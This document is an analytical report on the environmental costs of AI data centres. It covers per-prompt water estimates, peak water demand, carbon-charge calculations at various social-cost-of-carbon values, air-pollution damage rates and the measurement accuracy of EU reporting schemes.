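*Withdrawal* is all the water a site takes from a river, a well or a water main. *Consumption* is the part it doesn't return, mostly because the water evaporates. According to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), American data centres consume about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other users of public water. Most of a household's water goes down the drain, and the utility can treat it and return it to the river.

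Cooling a data centre takes two stages. Air or a closed loop of liquid first carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger without consuming water. The building then releases the heat outdoors. Cooling towers do this by evaporating water all year. Other sites use outside air and evaporate water only on hot days, and dry coolers use no water. A company can therefore truthfully advertise closed-loop cooling for its chips and still need a lot of water. Han and colleagues describe a new site with closed-loop chip cooling that has reserved about 30 million litres a day for the hottest weather.

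*Water usage effectiveness* (WUE) is the water a site consumes divided by the energy its computers use, in litres per kWh. Each year, the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses 21.9 million kWh and withdraws 3 million litres of water, half of which evaporates. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) therefore gives it a WUE of 0.07. Among the 12 data-centre companies that Han and colleagues compared, WUE in 2024 ranged from 0.06 to 1.36. If a company halves its servers' electricity use and its cooling water halves as a result, its WUE stays the same.

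Power stations that run on steam need water to condense it, while wind and solar farms need almost none. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses an American average of 3.14 litres consumed per kWh generated and cites a newer estimate of 4.35. The average withdrawal is far larger, about 44 litres per kWh, because many plants pass river water through once and return it warmer. Hydroelectric reservoirs also lose water to evaporation, and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to assign to electricity when the same reservoir supplies farms and towns. Chip factories use water too, but most estimates omit this for lack of data.

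### One prompt, from 0.12 to 93 millilitres

Elsworth and colleagues calculate the water for a Gemini prompt with this formula:

water per prompt = (total energy − overhead energy) × WUE

Google subtracts overhead energy before calculating a prompt's water use because water usage effectiveness (WUE) is defined per kWh of computing energy. Its average WUE is 1.15 litres per kWh, so the median prompt's 0.22 Wh of computing energy comes to 0.25 millilitres (mL). Google reports 0.26 mL, and the difference is probably rounding. The calculation counts only water consumed at the data centre, whereas Google's carbon figure for the same prompt includes emissions from power stations.

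The table shows the median prompt's water use, recalculated under wider and narrower boundaries. Google's data centres are spread around the world, so the American averages for power stations are only an illustration.

| What the figure includes | Calculation | mL |
|---|---|---|
| On-site consumption, accelerators only, most efficient sites | 0.10 Wh × 1.15 | 0.12 |
| On-site consumption, Google's method | 0.22 Wh × 1.15 | 0.25 |
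| On-site withdrawal, of which Google consumes 80% | 0.25 ÷ 0.8 | 0.32 |
| On-site and power-station consumption, at 3.14 litres per kWh | 0.25 + 0.24 Wh × 3.14 | 1.0 |
| The same, at 4.35 litres per kWh | 0.25 + 0.24 Wh × 4.35 | 1.3 |
| On-site and power-station withdrawal, without hydropower | 0.32 + 0.24 Wh × 43.8 | 10.8 |
| The same, with water that passes through hydroelectric dams | 0.32 + 0.24 Wh × 386 | 93 |

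Most people would reject the figure in the last row, since water that turns a turbine stays in the river. But all seven figures describe the same prompt, and any of them could appear in a headline as its "water use".

The best-known estimate is that GPT-3 consumed 10 to 50 mL of water per medium-length reply, or a 500 mL bottle for every 10 to 50 replies. Li and colleagues assumed 4 Wh of server energy per reply, based on OpenAI's statement that the model used about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages. They applied Microsoft's published WUE and PUE for each location and added the water consumed by power stations. At the American average, a reply consumed 16.9 mL, of which 2.2 mL was on site and 14.7 mL at power stations. The totals ranged from 7 mL in Ireland to 48 mL in Washington state, and the electricity supply accounts for nearly all of that difference.

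The American average is about 65 times Google's figure. Energy use accounts for a factor of 18 (4 Wh against 0.22 Wh), and the water counted for each kWh accounts for a factor of about 3.7. Elsworth and colleagues presented their 0.26 mL as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt* reports that Shaolei Ren, one of the GPT-3 researchers, objected that this compared an on-site figure with the highest of his totals. He is right, but the like-for-like gap, between 0.26 and 2.2 mL, is still more than eightfold. Most of it reflects the much lower energy use of an ordinary prompt in 2025.

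Mistral's figure of 45 mL for a 400-token reply counts the widest range of water uses of the three. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) includes the water used for electricity, cooling and server manufacture, and says the company had to approximate the chips' share, which was significant. Mistral published neither the energy used nor a breakdown of the water, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the figure comes from the model's size and how much from the range of uses counted. At Li and colleagues' US averages for water use per kWh, 45 mL would correspond to at most about 11 Wh, because some of the water went into making hardware.

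The ratio of water to energy can also help readers infer which water a company counted when it hasn't said. Altman's figures for an average ChatGPT query, 0.34 Wh and about 0.32 mL, imply 0.95 litres per kWh. American power stations consume more than three times that per kWh on average, so he was probably counting only the data centre's cooling water.

These figures do not cover heavy use. The median coding session, which Couch estimated at 41 Wh, would use about 43 mL of water on site at Google's WUE, or about 170 mL including the water used by power stations.

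### Why a litre is a poor unit of harm

Unlike the damage from carbon dioxide, the harm from using water depends on the place and the season. A litre evaporated during a drought can leave less for farms, rivers and households, while a litre evaporated beside a full reservoir in a wet winter may harm nobody. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that two-thirds of data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas that already had high water stress. To account for local scarcity, some analysts multiply each litre by a factor that is higher where water is scarcer. With invented factors of 0.5 for a wet region and 10 for a dry one, Google's median prompt would count 20 times as much in the dry region, even if the same volume evaporated in both.

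Data centres buy mostly treated drinking water from public systems, while power stations mostly use untreated water from rivers and lakes. A total that adds the two is a fair measure of volume but a poor guide to the strain on a town's supply. Han and colleagues make the same objection to comparisons between AI and hamburgers. A hamburger's published water footprint includes the rain that fell on the cattle feed, and less than 2% of the meat's footprint may come from public water systems.

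A water utility has to build pumps, pipes and treatment plants large enough for the hottest day of the year, so water use on that day often matters more to it than the annual total. Engineers describe this with the *peaking factor*, a customer's highest daily use divided by its average daily use.

| Site or group of users, from Han and colleagues | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users other than data centres, combined | 1.5 to 2.5 | Typical range |
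| Phoenix, cooling towers | At least 2.2 | Monthly data, adjusted |
| Iowa, evaporation on hot days only | At least 6.5 | Monthly meter readings, adjusted |
| Prince William County, Virginia, all data centres | 10 | Measured, 2024 |
| Wisconsin, evaporation for up to 480 hours a year | Over 30 | Planned |

The planned figure probably overstates the real peak, since companies ask for spare capacity in case of extreme heat, but the utility has to reserve the full amount. The Wisconsin site asked for 2.6 million litres a day, though it would average only about 87,000, including toilets and kitchens. Han and colleagues put the cost of new water capacity at $10 million to $40 million per million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day. At that rate, meeting the site's request would cost $7 million to $28 million. An ordinary customer with the same annual use and a peaking factor of 2 would need about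 a fifteenth of the capacity, but a charge per litre would bill both the same amount.

WUE can improve while peak water demand gets worse. An operator that replaces cooling towers with air cooling, and evaporates water only in heatwaves, uses much less water over the year but needs it when other users' demand is also high. This is why data centres can strain local supplies even though their share of national water use looks small. Han and colleagues project that American data centres will withdraw about 0.6% to 1.1% of the public water supply in 2030 if water use per kWh stays at its 2024 level. Between 2024 and 2030, they would need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new peak capacity, compared with New York City's average supply of about 3.8 billion. The capacity estimate assumes a peaking factor of 4.5, and falls by more than half if water use per kWh drops 10% a year.

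English meter readings show the same pattern. Alexander (2026), in *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand*, reports that the Environment Agency found a clear summer peak in metered use at about 200 data centres. Six users took 65% of the 1,066 million litres, while two-thirds of sites were small customers using under a million litres a year. But one proposal described by Affinity Water, which supplies the area west of London, sought 21 million litres a day, at least seven times what all 200 sites used on an average day. Even techUK, the industry's trade body, accepts that when data centres use water matters more than how much they use in total.

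Peak demand can also raise costs for neighbours. In Newton County, Georgia, where a data centre asked for more water than the system had to spare, officials expected upgrades for new industrial demand and other growth to raise water rates by 33% over two years unless they found outside money. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company agreed to pay $25 million for improvements to the water and sewage systems. If a developer pays the full cost of added capacity, a corrective tax on that capacity would charge the developer twice.

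### Saving water with electricity

Evaporating water removes heat using little electricity, so a site that avoids it usually needs more electricity for fans and chillers. Technology companies say that water cooling cuts a data centre's electricity demand by 25% to 35% in peak summer conditions. The difference over a whole year is smaller. Han and colleagues compared two Nevada sites run by the same company and found that PUE was 6% to 10% higher at the one that mostly avoids evaporation.

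Suppose a site with cooling towers has a WUE of 1.1 and a PUE of 1.10, and that switching to dry cooling would cut the WUE to zero and raise the PUE to 1.20. For each kWh of computing, the switch saves 1.1 litres on site, but the extra 0.1 kWh of electricity consumes 0.31 litres at power stations, at the American average. Total water use falls by 17%, and emissions rise by 9%. Li and colleagues warn that dry cooling could add to overall water stress through the power stations, but on these numbers that would be unusual. It could happen in Washington state, where they estimate that generating electricity consumes 9.5 litres per kWh. There, the extra 0.1 kWh would consume 0.95 litres, the same amount that Microsoft's data centres in the state evaporate per kWh of computing.

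The stronger objection to a charge per litre is that it would push operators towards dry cooling, which adds most to electricity demand on the hottest afternoons, when air conditioners are already straining the grid. Han and colleagues suggest that water and power utilities plan together, so that data centres evaporate water when electricity is short and use more electricity when water is short. A flat charge on either one would discourage operators from using more of it when the other is short.

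The best location for cutting carbon can also differ from the best location for saving water. Hydropower emits little carbon but can lose a lot of water to evaporation. In five days of data from Virginia's grid, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the carbon emitted and the water consumed per kWh (0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so moving work to cut one could easily increase the other.

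### Utility records and a charge per use

Water utilities already meter each site's withdrawals for billing. Some of these records are public. The Iowa figures above come from a local utility's monthly reports, which list its largest customers. Where the sewer connection has a meter too, subtracting discharge from withdrawal gives consumption. Utilities also know how much capacity they have promised each site, but often keep this confidential at the customer's request. For power stations, the US Energy Information Administration has begun to publish monthly withdrawal and consumption for each plant.

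These records have gaps even for individual sites. Han and colleagues had only monthly totals for Iowa, so they multiplied by a standard factor of 1.5 to estimate the peak day. Affinity Water complains that British planning rules class data centres as general industrial or commercial use, which makes them hard to identify. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than a third of operators measure WUE. Mandatory reporting could close these gaps, and it would matter for any kind of water charge.

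A charge on each prompt would need much more information. The provider would first have to divide the site's computing energy among requests, which involves all the difficulties of attribution. It would then need to know where and when each request ran, and whether the machines that ran it relied on evaporative cooling. The Wisconsin site needs its cooling water for the non-AI servers, so a charge that spread the water evenly over all computing there would bill AI users for cooling servers they don't use.

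Timing raises the same problem for water as the difference between average and marginal rates does for emissions. Suppose a site evaporates 2 litres per kWh during its 480 hottest hours and nothing for the rest of the year. Its annual WUE is 0.11, so a prompt that uses 0.22 Wh would be charged for 0.024 mL whenever it ran, although it consumes 0.44 mL in the hottest hours and nothing at other times. The charge would give users no reason to avoid the hottest hours.

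*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from its researchers' own AI work, which consumed about 15.9 million litres of water. All of it was consumed at power stations, because their data centre evaporates none. They argue that policy should target cooling systems and electricity generation rather than the characteristics of AI workloads. This goes slightly too far, since a longer reply uses more electricity and therefore more water at a steam plant. But the paper is right about on-site water, which depends mainly on a cooling system that users don't choose and can't see. A charge on the site's peak-day withdrawal would fall on the company that chose the system, and would need only a meter that the utility reads every day.

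## How large a charge for the harm would be

The corrective charge on a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the emissions it causes multiplied by the *social cost of carbon*, which is the money value of the damage one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over all the years it warms the climate. In its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave a central value of $190 a tonne.

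At $190 a tonne, each gram costs 0.019 cents. Google's location-based emission factor of 345 grams per kWh therefore gives a charge of 6.6 cents per kWh, and its market-based factor of 94 grams gives 1.8 cents.

| What the charge falls on | Energy | Charge at 345 g per kWh | Charge at 94 g per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kWh | 1 kWh | 6.6 cents | 1.8 cents |
| A million of Google's median prompts | 240 kWh | $16 | $4 |
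| Hausfather's median agentic session | 0.6 kWh | 3.9 cents | 1.1 cents |
| One hour of an Nvidia H100 | 1.07 kWh | 7.0 cents | 1.9 cents |

Someone who sends 100 ordinary prompts a day would owe about 57 cents a year at the higher rate. The figure for the H100 uses Microsoft's assumptions of a PUE of 1.2 and an average draw of 7.14 kilowatts for a server with eight chips. Each chip accounts for 1.07 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling.

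### The effect on the price of compute

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median cloud rental price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023 that includes the H100. A charge of 7 cents an hour would raise that price by 4.4%. The percentage increase for an H100 would probably be smaller, because the group also contains older, cheaper chips.

The newest chips rented for a median of $5.45 an hour. Wickham's figures for a server of that generation are 12.7 kilowatts and a PUE of 1.25, or 1.98 kilowatts per chip. The charge would be 13 cents an hour, or 2.4% of the price. These chips use nearly twice as much power as an H100 but rent for more than three times as much as the older group.

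The next table starts from the 4.4% case and changes one input at a time. The two higher rental prices are the H100 list prices of the cloud companies Lambda and Microsoft Azure, which IntuitionLabs collected in autumn 2026.

| Input changed | Charge per H100-hour | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| None ($190, 345 g, 1.07 kW, $1.60) | 7.0 cents | 4.4% |
| Carbon value of $50 | 1.8 cents | 1.2% |
| Carbon value of $340 | 12.6 cents | 7.9% |
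| 94 g per kWh, after credit for clean power | 1.9 cents | 1.2% |
| 640 g per kWh, gas turbines on site | 13.0 cents | 8.1% |
| Server at its maximum of 10.2 kW | 10.0 cents | 6.3% |
| PUE of 1.45 | 8.5 cents | 5.3% |
| Rental price of $3.99 | 7.0 cents | 1.8% |
| Rental price of $12.29 | 7.0 cents | 0.6% |

The percentage is smaller for customers who buy tokens, because the price of a token also covers the model developer's other costs and profit. Couch estimates 75.5 Wh per dollar spent at Anthropic's list prices, which implies a charge of 0.5 cents per dollar. Wickham's estimate of 200 Wh implies 1.3 cents.

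These charges are small compared with ordinary changes in the market price of computing. The investor Tom Tunguz reported that the price of an hour on Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026, an increase about 20 times the 13-cent charge. Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, argues that a carbon-based tax on AI would not deter AI development. The small size of the charge at the EPA's carbon value supports this.

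### The value of a tonne

Most of the damage from a tonne emitted today will happen decades or centuries from now, so its present value depends heavily on the *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future costs. Damage of $1,000 a hundred years from now counts as $226 today at a rate of 1.5%, $138 at 2% and $85 at 2.5%. Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the EPA's figures for a tonne emitted in 2020 as $340, $190 and $120 at those three rates. The central value rises to $210 for 2025 and $230 for 2030, so a charge of $190 is already slightly low.

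| Carbon value | Per tonne | Charge per kWh at 345 g |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2019 power-plant rule | $1 to $8 | 0.03 to 0.3 cents |
| US, before the EPA's 2023 update | $51 | 1.8 cents |
| EPA 2023, discount rate of 2.5% | $120 | 4.1 cents |
| EPA 2023, 2% (central) | $190 | 6.6 cents |
| EPA 2023, 1.5% | $340 | 11.7 cents |
| UK, 2025 | £273 | 9.4 pence |
| Germany, 2026, lower value | €350 | 12.1 euro cents |
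| Germany, 2026, higher value | €1,000 | 34.5 euro cents |

The values in the first row come from the first Trump administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) explains that the administration used discount rates of 3% and 7% and counted only damage inside the United States. At 7%, the $1,000 of damage a century away counts as little more than a dollar.

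Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, recommends two values and asks analysts to try both. Its *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) gives €1,000 if the welfare of future generations counts equally with that of people alive now, and €350 if the welfare of people alive now counts somewhat more. Both figures value damage in poorer countries as if everyone had German incomes. In *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, the agency says its model covers only farming, deaths from heat, energy use in buildings and sea-level rise. It expects that including other effects, such as extreme weather, migration and tipping points, would raise the figures at least tenfold.

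Britain bases its value on the cost of cutting emissions instead of the damage they cause. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks British impact assessments, explains in *Carbon valuation* (2025) that £273 is the cost of the most expensive emission cuts needed to meet the country's legal targets. Officials chose this approach partly because estimates of damage are so uncertain, but they still put a range of 50% either way on their figure. The two approaches give the same number only if the targets are set where cutting one more tonne costs as much as the damage it prevents.

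The United States no longer has an official carbon value. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told federal agencies that there would be no uniform estimate, and that they should not put a dollar figure on emissions even where court rulings oblige them to count them. Clark's reason was that the uncertainties are too great. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that the EPA soon proposed to repeal limits on power-station emissions without pricing the climate damage. An analysis that leaves the damage out treats it as zero, which is below every value in the table, including the first Trump administration's. If Congress wanted a corrective tax, it would have to write a carbon value into the law or direct an agency to set one.

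### Published rates for data centres

Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calculated an electricity tax rate for data centres. The IMF's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024) puts the rate at 3.2 cents per kWh, or 5.2 cents with the health costs of local air pollution included, and estimates that the tax could raise up to $18 billion a year worldwide. The economists would prefer a broad carbon price that countries coordinate, and offer the electricity tax as a substitute.

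The method comes from an earlier study of cryptocurrency mining. *Cryptocarbon* (Hebous and Vernon, 2023) starts with a carbon price of $75 a tonne, which is meant to be consistent with limiting warming to 2°C. It then calculates the tax per kWh that would charge miners the same amount, given the power stations in each country. If the data-centre rate rests on a price of $75 to $85, it implies an emission factor of about 380 to 430 grams per kWh. That is fairly close to Google's 345, so the IMF rate is about half of the 6.6 cents almost entirely because its carbon price is lower.

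The most detailed recent estimate, *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), uses records of the location and power of about 2,800 operating data centres. It calculates each site's annual electricity use by multiplying the power of its computing equipment by its PUE and the hours in a year, assuming that sites run at 55% of capacity. It then applies the regional grid's average emission rates and uses an air-quality model to estimate how much fine-particle pollution the power stations add in each county and how many people die early as a result. It values each death at about $10 million, a standard figure based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying.

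In 2025 the data centres used 251 terawatt-hours (billions of kWh) and caused $24.6 billion of damage, or 9.8 cents per kWh. Of that total, $20.0 billion was damage to the climate and $4.6 billion was from air pollution. Climate damage accounts for 8.0 cents per kWh. Muller uses about $190 a tonne, as in the 6.6-cent estimate above, but the figure is higher because the American grids in the study emit more per kWh, roughly 420 grams.

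Muller's total ranges from $9.9 billion to $33.6 billion, but the rate is less uncertain than the total. The upper end comes from assuming that data centres run at 75% of capacity, which raises electricity use and damage by the same proportion and leaves the rate unchanged. A carbon value of about $50 would cut the rate to 3.9 cents, and a higher estimate of how deadly fine particles are would raise it to 12.2. The total also includes cryptocurrency mines, which use a fifth of the electricity and cause a quarter of the damage. Without them the rate would be about 9.2 cents.

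The IMF's rates and Muller's both put the average cost of air pollution at about 2 cents per kWh, but the cost varies widely by place. Among the ten states whose data centres cause the most damage, the air-pollution cost ranges from 0.7 cents per kWh in Arizona to 4.1 in Iowa, and the total cost from 6.6 cents in Oregon to 15.2 in Iowa. In six of the ten, the total is greater than the average price businesses pay for electricity.

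Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more deaths than Muller in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*. They simulated which power stations supplied data centres in 2023 and how the pollution spread and reacted in the air. They estimate 513 early deaths a year from fine particles and 137 from ozone, which Muller does not count. At $10 million each, the particle deaths alone would cost $5.1 billion, more than Muller's figure for 2025, although data centres used less electricity in 2023. A likely reason is that the simulation identifies the coal plants that respond to extra demand, while Muller uses regional averages. If so, a charge of 2 cents is too low for one more kWh.

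Both estimates cover only grid electricity, but data centres can also pollute from their own sites. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) attributes a cross-state air-pollution hotspot to turbines at a single site. In one scenario in Next 10's *California data center emissions tripled from 2019 to 2023*, the health costs of the grid power that data centres use fall by $14 million between 2023 and 2028 because gas plants close, even though the data centres use 49% more grid power. The costs of pollution from their own sites keep rising because of diesel backup generators. A fixed national rate for air pollution would reflect neither change.

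### Grid costs and water

Higher household bills are harder to turn into a rate. Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Power Hungry*, an IMF working paper, found that AI's demand could raise American electricity prices by 8.6% if renewables and transmission lines grow slowly. Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, use a simple market model to show that existing customers are likely to be worse off in the short run. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) cites Pennsylvania, where bills rose 13% in a year, and proposes a tax on data centres to help pay for the grid.

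The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, cites a comparison that found almost identical average electricity prices in 2025 in the ten states with the most data centres (14.46 cents per kWh) and in all the others (14.39). This is weak evidence that data centres do not raise prices, because companies look for cheap electricity, so prices in a state with many data centres could have started well below the average and risen to it.

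Even a reliable estimate of the price increase would not give the corrective rate, because most of the extra money customers pay is a transfer to the owners of power stations. Suppose data centres use 6% of a region's electricity and raise the price by one cent per kWh for everyone. The other customers pay the extra cent on the remaining 94%, or about 16 cents for each kWh the data centres use, which is more than twice the carbon charge. Of these costs, only the much smaller cost of grid equipment built for a data centre belongs in the rate, and only where no contract already recovers it.

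Water has no equivalent of the carbon value, but the cost of new supply capacity gives a rough scale. A million gallons a day of capacity could serve about 270 million kWh of computing a year, at Google's average of 1.15 litres per kWh and with peak-day use 4.5 times the average. Han and colleagues put the cost of that capacity at $10 million to $40 million, which comes to 0.2 to 0.7 cents per kWh when spread over 20 years without interest. This is about a tenth of the carbon charge or less, but it leaves out the harm to rivers and other water users in a drought, which could be far larger in a dry region.

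### Power stations that already pay for carbon

In the European Union, power stations must buy an allowance for each tonne they emit. Energy Market Price (2026) reports that allowances averaged nearly €74 in 2025. Generators include this in what they charge, so a data centre on a grid emitting 345 grams per kWh already pays about 2.6 euro cents per kWh for carbon through its electricity bill. To avoid charging for the same harm twice, a tax should cover only the difference:

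charge per kWh = emission factor × (carbon value − carbon price already paid)

Subtracting what power stations already pay for allowances lowers the charge from 12.1 to 9.5 euro cents per kWh at Germany's lower carbon value of €350 a tonne. At €75, which is close to the IMF's value, it leaves almost no charge. Muller's damage estimates are gross, meaning that they ignore such payments, so they need the same correction wherever power stations buy allowances. Most of the world's emissions carry a much lower price. Hebous and Vernon give a global average of $18 a tonne including fuel taxes, and about $5 for explicit carbon prices alone. At 345 grams per kWh, those come to 0.6 and 0.2 US cents per kWh.

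The European scheme also caps total emissions, so using an extra kWh may not increase them. If the cap holds, the corrective charge for carbon is zero, however high the estimated harm per tonne, and a tax on AI would mostly make allowances cheaper for other buyers. This argument is weaker if governments respond to high prices by loosening the cap, and it does not apply to air pollution, which still harms people downwind.

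### Whether AI's benefits cancel the charge

Albrecht's argument for a subsidy would lower the rate, perhaps below zero. He describes computing as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which leads to inventions in other industries that its makers never get paid for. He is less sure of the size of these benefits than his title suggests. He concedes that much of the learning in chip-making may stay inside Nvidia, and he distrusts externality arguments in general because people can claim an externality for anything.

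The whole carbon charge would be 7 cents an hour, or 4.4% of the older chips' rental price. An external benefit of the same size would equal it, and nobody can measure such benefits that precisely. But dropping the charge for that reason would remove the incentive to choose hydroelectric power over coal power.

Muller compares AI's damage with its economic gain. If AI accounts for 15% of data centres' electricity, it caused about $3.7 billion of damage in 2025. That would be 2.4% of the gain if AI raised American output by 0.5%, and 12% if it raised output by only 0.1%. The 15% share is probably out of date, but if the larger gain is right, AI would be well worth having even if it did several times as much damage. The comparison is a reason not to ban data centres, but it has little bearing on the tax rate. Most of the extra output goes to companies that pay for AI and profit from it, so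 it is a private benefit. In the brickworks example, the right tax was $30 even though the builder gained $50 from each batch.

### Which uncertainty matters more

The size of a charge per kWh depends far more on the value placed on a tonne of carbon than on how accurately energy is measured. A utility meter's error hardly affects the bill, while the EPA's values range from $120 to $340 a tonne and Germany's higher value is about three times its lower one. The IMF has also used very different values. BusinessWorld's *Economic output gains from AI likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF* reports that in 2025 the IMF priced the extra emissions from AI's growth up to 2030 at $39 a tonne, or $51 billion to $66 billion in total. At $190 a tonne, the same emissions would cost about $250 billion to $320 billion.

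Measurement matters more when the charge falls on each request, because the calculation then also depends on an energy estimate. Suppose the energy could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the emission factor by two and the carbon value by three. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up, and the charge could be wrong by a factor of about 4.4. Measuring the energy perfectly would reduce that only to 3.7, while agreeing on the carbon value would reduce it to 2.7. For a closed model, outsiders' estimates of the energy might be wrong by a factor of six, which would make energy the largest source of error.

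If a law sets the carbon value at $95 and the true damage is $190, every provider pays half of what it should, and a provider that causes twice the emissions still pays twice as much. But if a formula overstates one provider's energy use sixfold and is accurate for a rival, customers have a reason to switch to the rival even when the rival emits more.

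## How accurate a taxable figure must be, and what records exist

Governments already charge for quantities that nobody measures perfectly, and some of their rules limit how much error is allowed. Those limits are a standard for judging whether a measure of AI's energy, water or emissions is accurate enough to tax.

### Error limits in existing charges

European law sorts the electricity meters used for billing into three accuracy classes. The manufacturer Schneider Electric gives the tolerances as 2% for class A, 1% for class B and 0.5% for class C. These figures are nominal because the permitted error varies with current and temperature under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014). The European Union updated these rules in 2026 for meters that measure direct current, which some data centres use to distribute power.

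A site that drew 150 megawatts all year would use about 1.3 billion kWh and owe $87 million at the carbon charge of 6.6 cents per kWh. A 0.5% meter error would change that bill by only about $430,000.

The EU Emissions Trading System, under which power stations and factories buy carbon allowances, accepts somewhat more error. Most companies in it calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets four tiers for measuring that fuel, with a maximum uncertainty of 7.5%, 5%, 2.5% or 1.5% over the reporting period. For waste gas burned in a flare, the limit is as loose as 17.5%. The largest emitters must normally meet the strictest tier. Sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year must check that they meet their tier but need not submit the evidence (European Commission, 2021). Gas turbines at a data centre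 would pass that threshold at an average output of about 4.5 megawatts, assuming they emit 640 grams per kWh.

The same regulation lets a company use a lower tier if better measurement would cost more than it is worth. The 2018 text values the improvement at €20 for each tonne of uncertainty it removes. Suppose a plant emits 500,000 tonnes a year and measures its fuel to within 2.5%, but its tier requires 1.5%. The difference is 1% of its emissions, or 5,000 tonnes, so the improvement is worth €100,000 a year. The company has to install a better meter if that costs less than €100,000 a year.

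This definition of "well enough" is useful for AI too. The carbon charge on a million of Google's median prompts is about $16, so nobody should spend much to measure one prompt precisely. But a provider that answers a billion such prompts a day would owe $5.8 million a year, and a formula that overstated its energy use sixfold would add $29 million a year, which is easily enough to justify metering its servers.

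Charges also need a rule for missing data. For very small sources, the trading system lets companies use a conservative estimate, one unlikely to be too low. The European Commission's guide to the rules, *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), gives a diesel backup generator as an example.

The EU's carbon border charge has applied to imports such as steel and cement since January 2026. An importer without verified emissions figures from the foreign factory pays according to a default value for that product and country. For most goods the Commission adds a mark-up of 10% to the default in 2026, rising to 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

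Suppose the default for a tonne of steel is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which becomes 2.6 with the 30% mark-up. A factory that emits 2 tonnes saves its customers money by having its figures verified, but one that emits 3 tonnes has no reason to. Its customers pay for 2.6 tonnes, and the other 0.4 goes uncharged. A norm rate for tokens, a standard amount charged when nobody can verify the real one, would have the same weakness.

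### How the measures of AI compare

| Quantity | Typical error | Who holds the record | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site electricity | 0.5–2% | The utility, or the operator for power generated on site | Yes, by testing the meter and comparing bills |
| Site water | About 2% at normal flow, 5% at low flow | The water utility, or the operator for private wells | Yes for withdrawal; consumption also needs a meter on the sewer |
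| Fuel burned on site | 1.5–7.5% | The fuel supplier and the operator | Yes, from deliveries and meter readings |
| Grid emissions | Fourfold to tenfold, depending on the kind of emission factor | Power stations, grid operators and government agencies | Yes for average emissions; marginal emissions depend on a model |
| Compute hours | Almost none in the count, but energy per hour differs about twofold between chip generations | The cloud provider | Customers can check their own bills, but not the provider's own use |
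| Tokens | Almost none in the count, but energy per token has differed 63-fold on one server | The AI provider | Business customers can check their own bills |
| Energy per request | Over 20% of a batch's energy assigned to the wrong requests when divided by tokens; up to sixfold in outside estimates | The AI provider | No, unless the provider opens its logs and meters |

Measurements of electricity, water and fuel use meet the standards of existing charges, and someone other than the taxpayer usually holds a record of them. Compute hours and tokens are easy to count but poor measures of harm, because the energy used per unit varies far more than the 7.5% that the trading system allows.

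Most of the range in grid emissions estimates comes from whether they use average, market-based or marginal emission factors. Better meters would not narrow this range, but a law could by specifying which factor to use.

### Europe's reporting scheme for data centres

The most ambitious reporting law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), covers whole data centres. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report each year on the previous calendar year. They measure total energy where the supply enters the site, record backup generators separately, and measure the computers' share at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that protect the servers. They must also keep a record of their meters and measurement points for ten years, which an auditor would need to check a tax return.

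Only 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres reported in the first round, due in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a report by consultants. The consultants had no usable reports from six countries, including Czechia and Romania. Germany had 335 of the 770, and in Ireland 18 of an estimated 123 sites reported.

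The resulting 35% is not a true compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 rests largely on a voluntary directory that includes sites too small to be covered, and 101 of the sites that reported were also below the threshold. Energy use suggests a larger gap. The average site reported 19.8 million kWh, or about 15 terawatt-hours for the whole group. The European Commission (2025) estimates that EU data centres used 70 terawatt-hours in 2024, so the reporting sites accounted for roughly a fifth of the total.

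The consultants judged 76.8% of the reporting sites to be reliable. The rest gave at least one implausible figure, such as a PUE that was far too high. Some reported more energy than their equipment could use at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year. The average site had 17,075 kilowatts of equipment that used 15.5 million kWh, which is only about 905 hours at full power, but dividing the median energy by the median power gives about 4,200 hours. The gap is most likely due to a few operators entering their power in the wrong units. A tax authority could catch most such errors by comparing a return with the utility's bill, which the consultants did not have.

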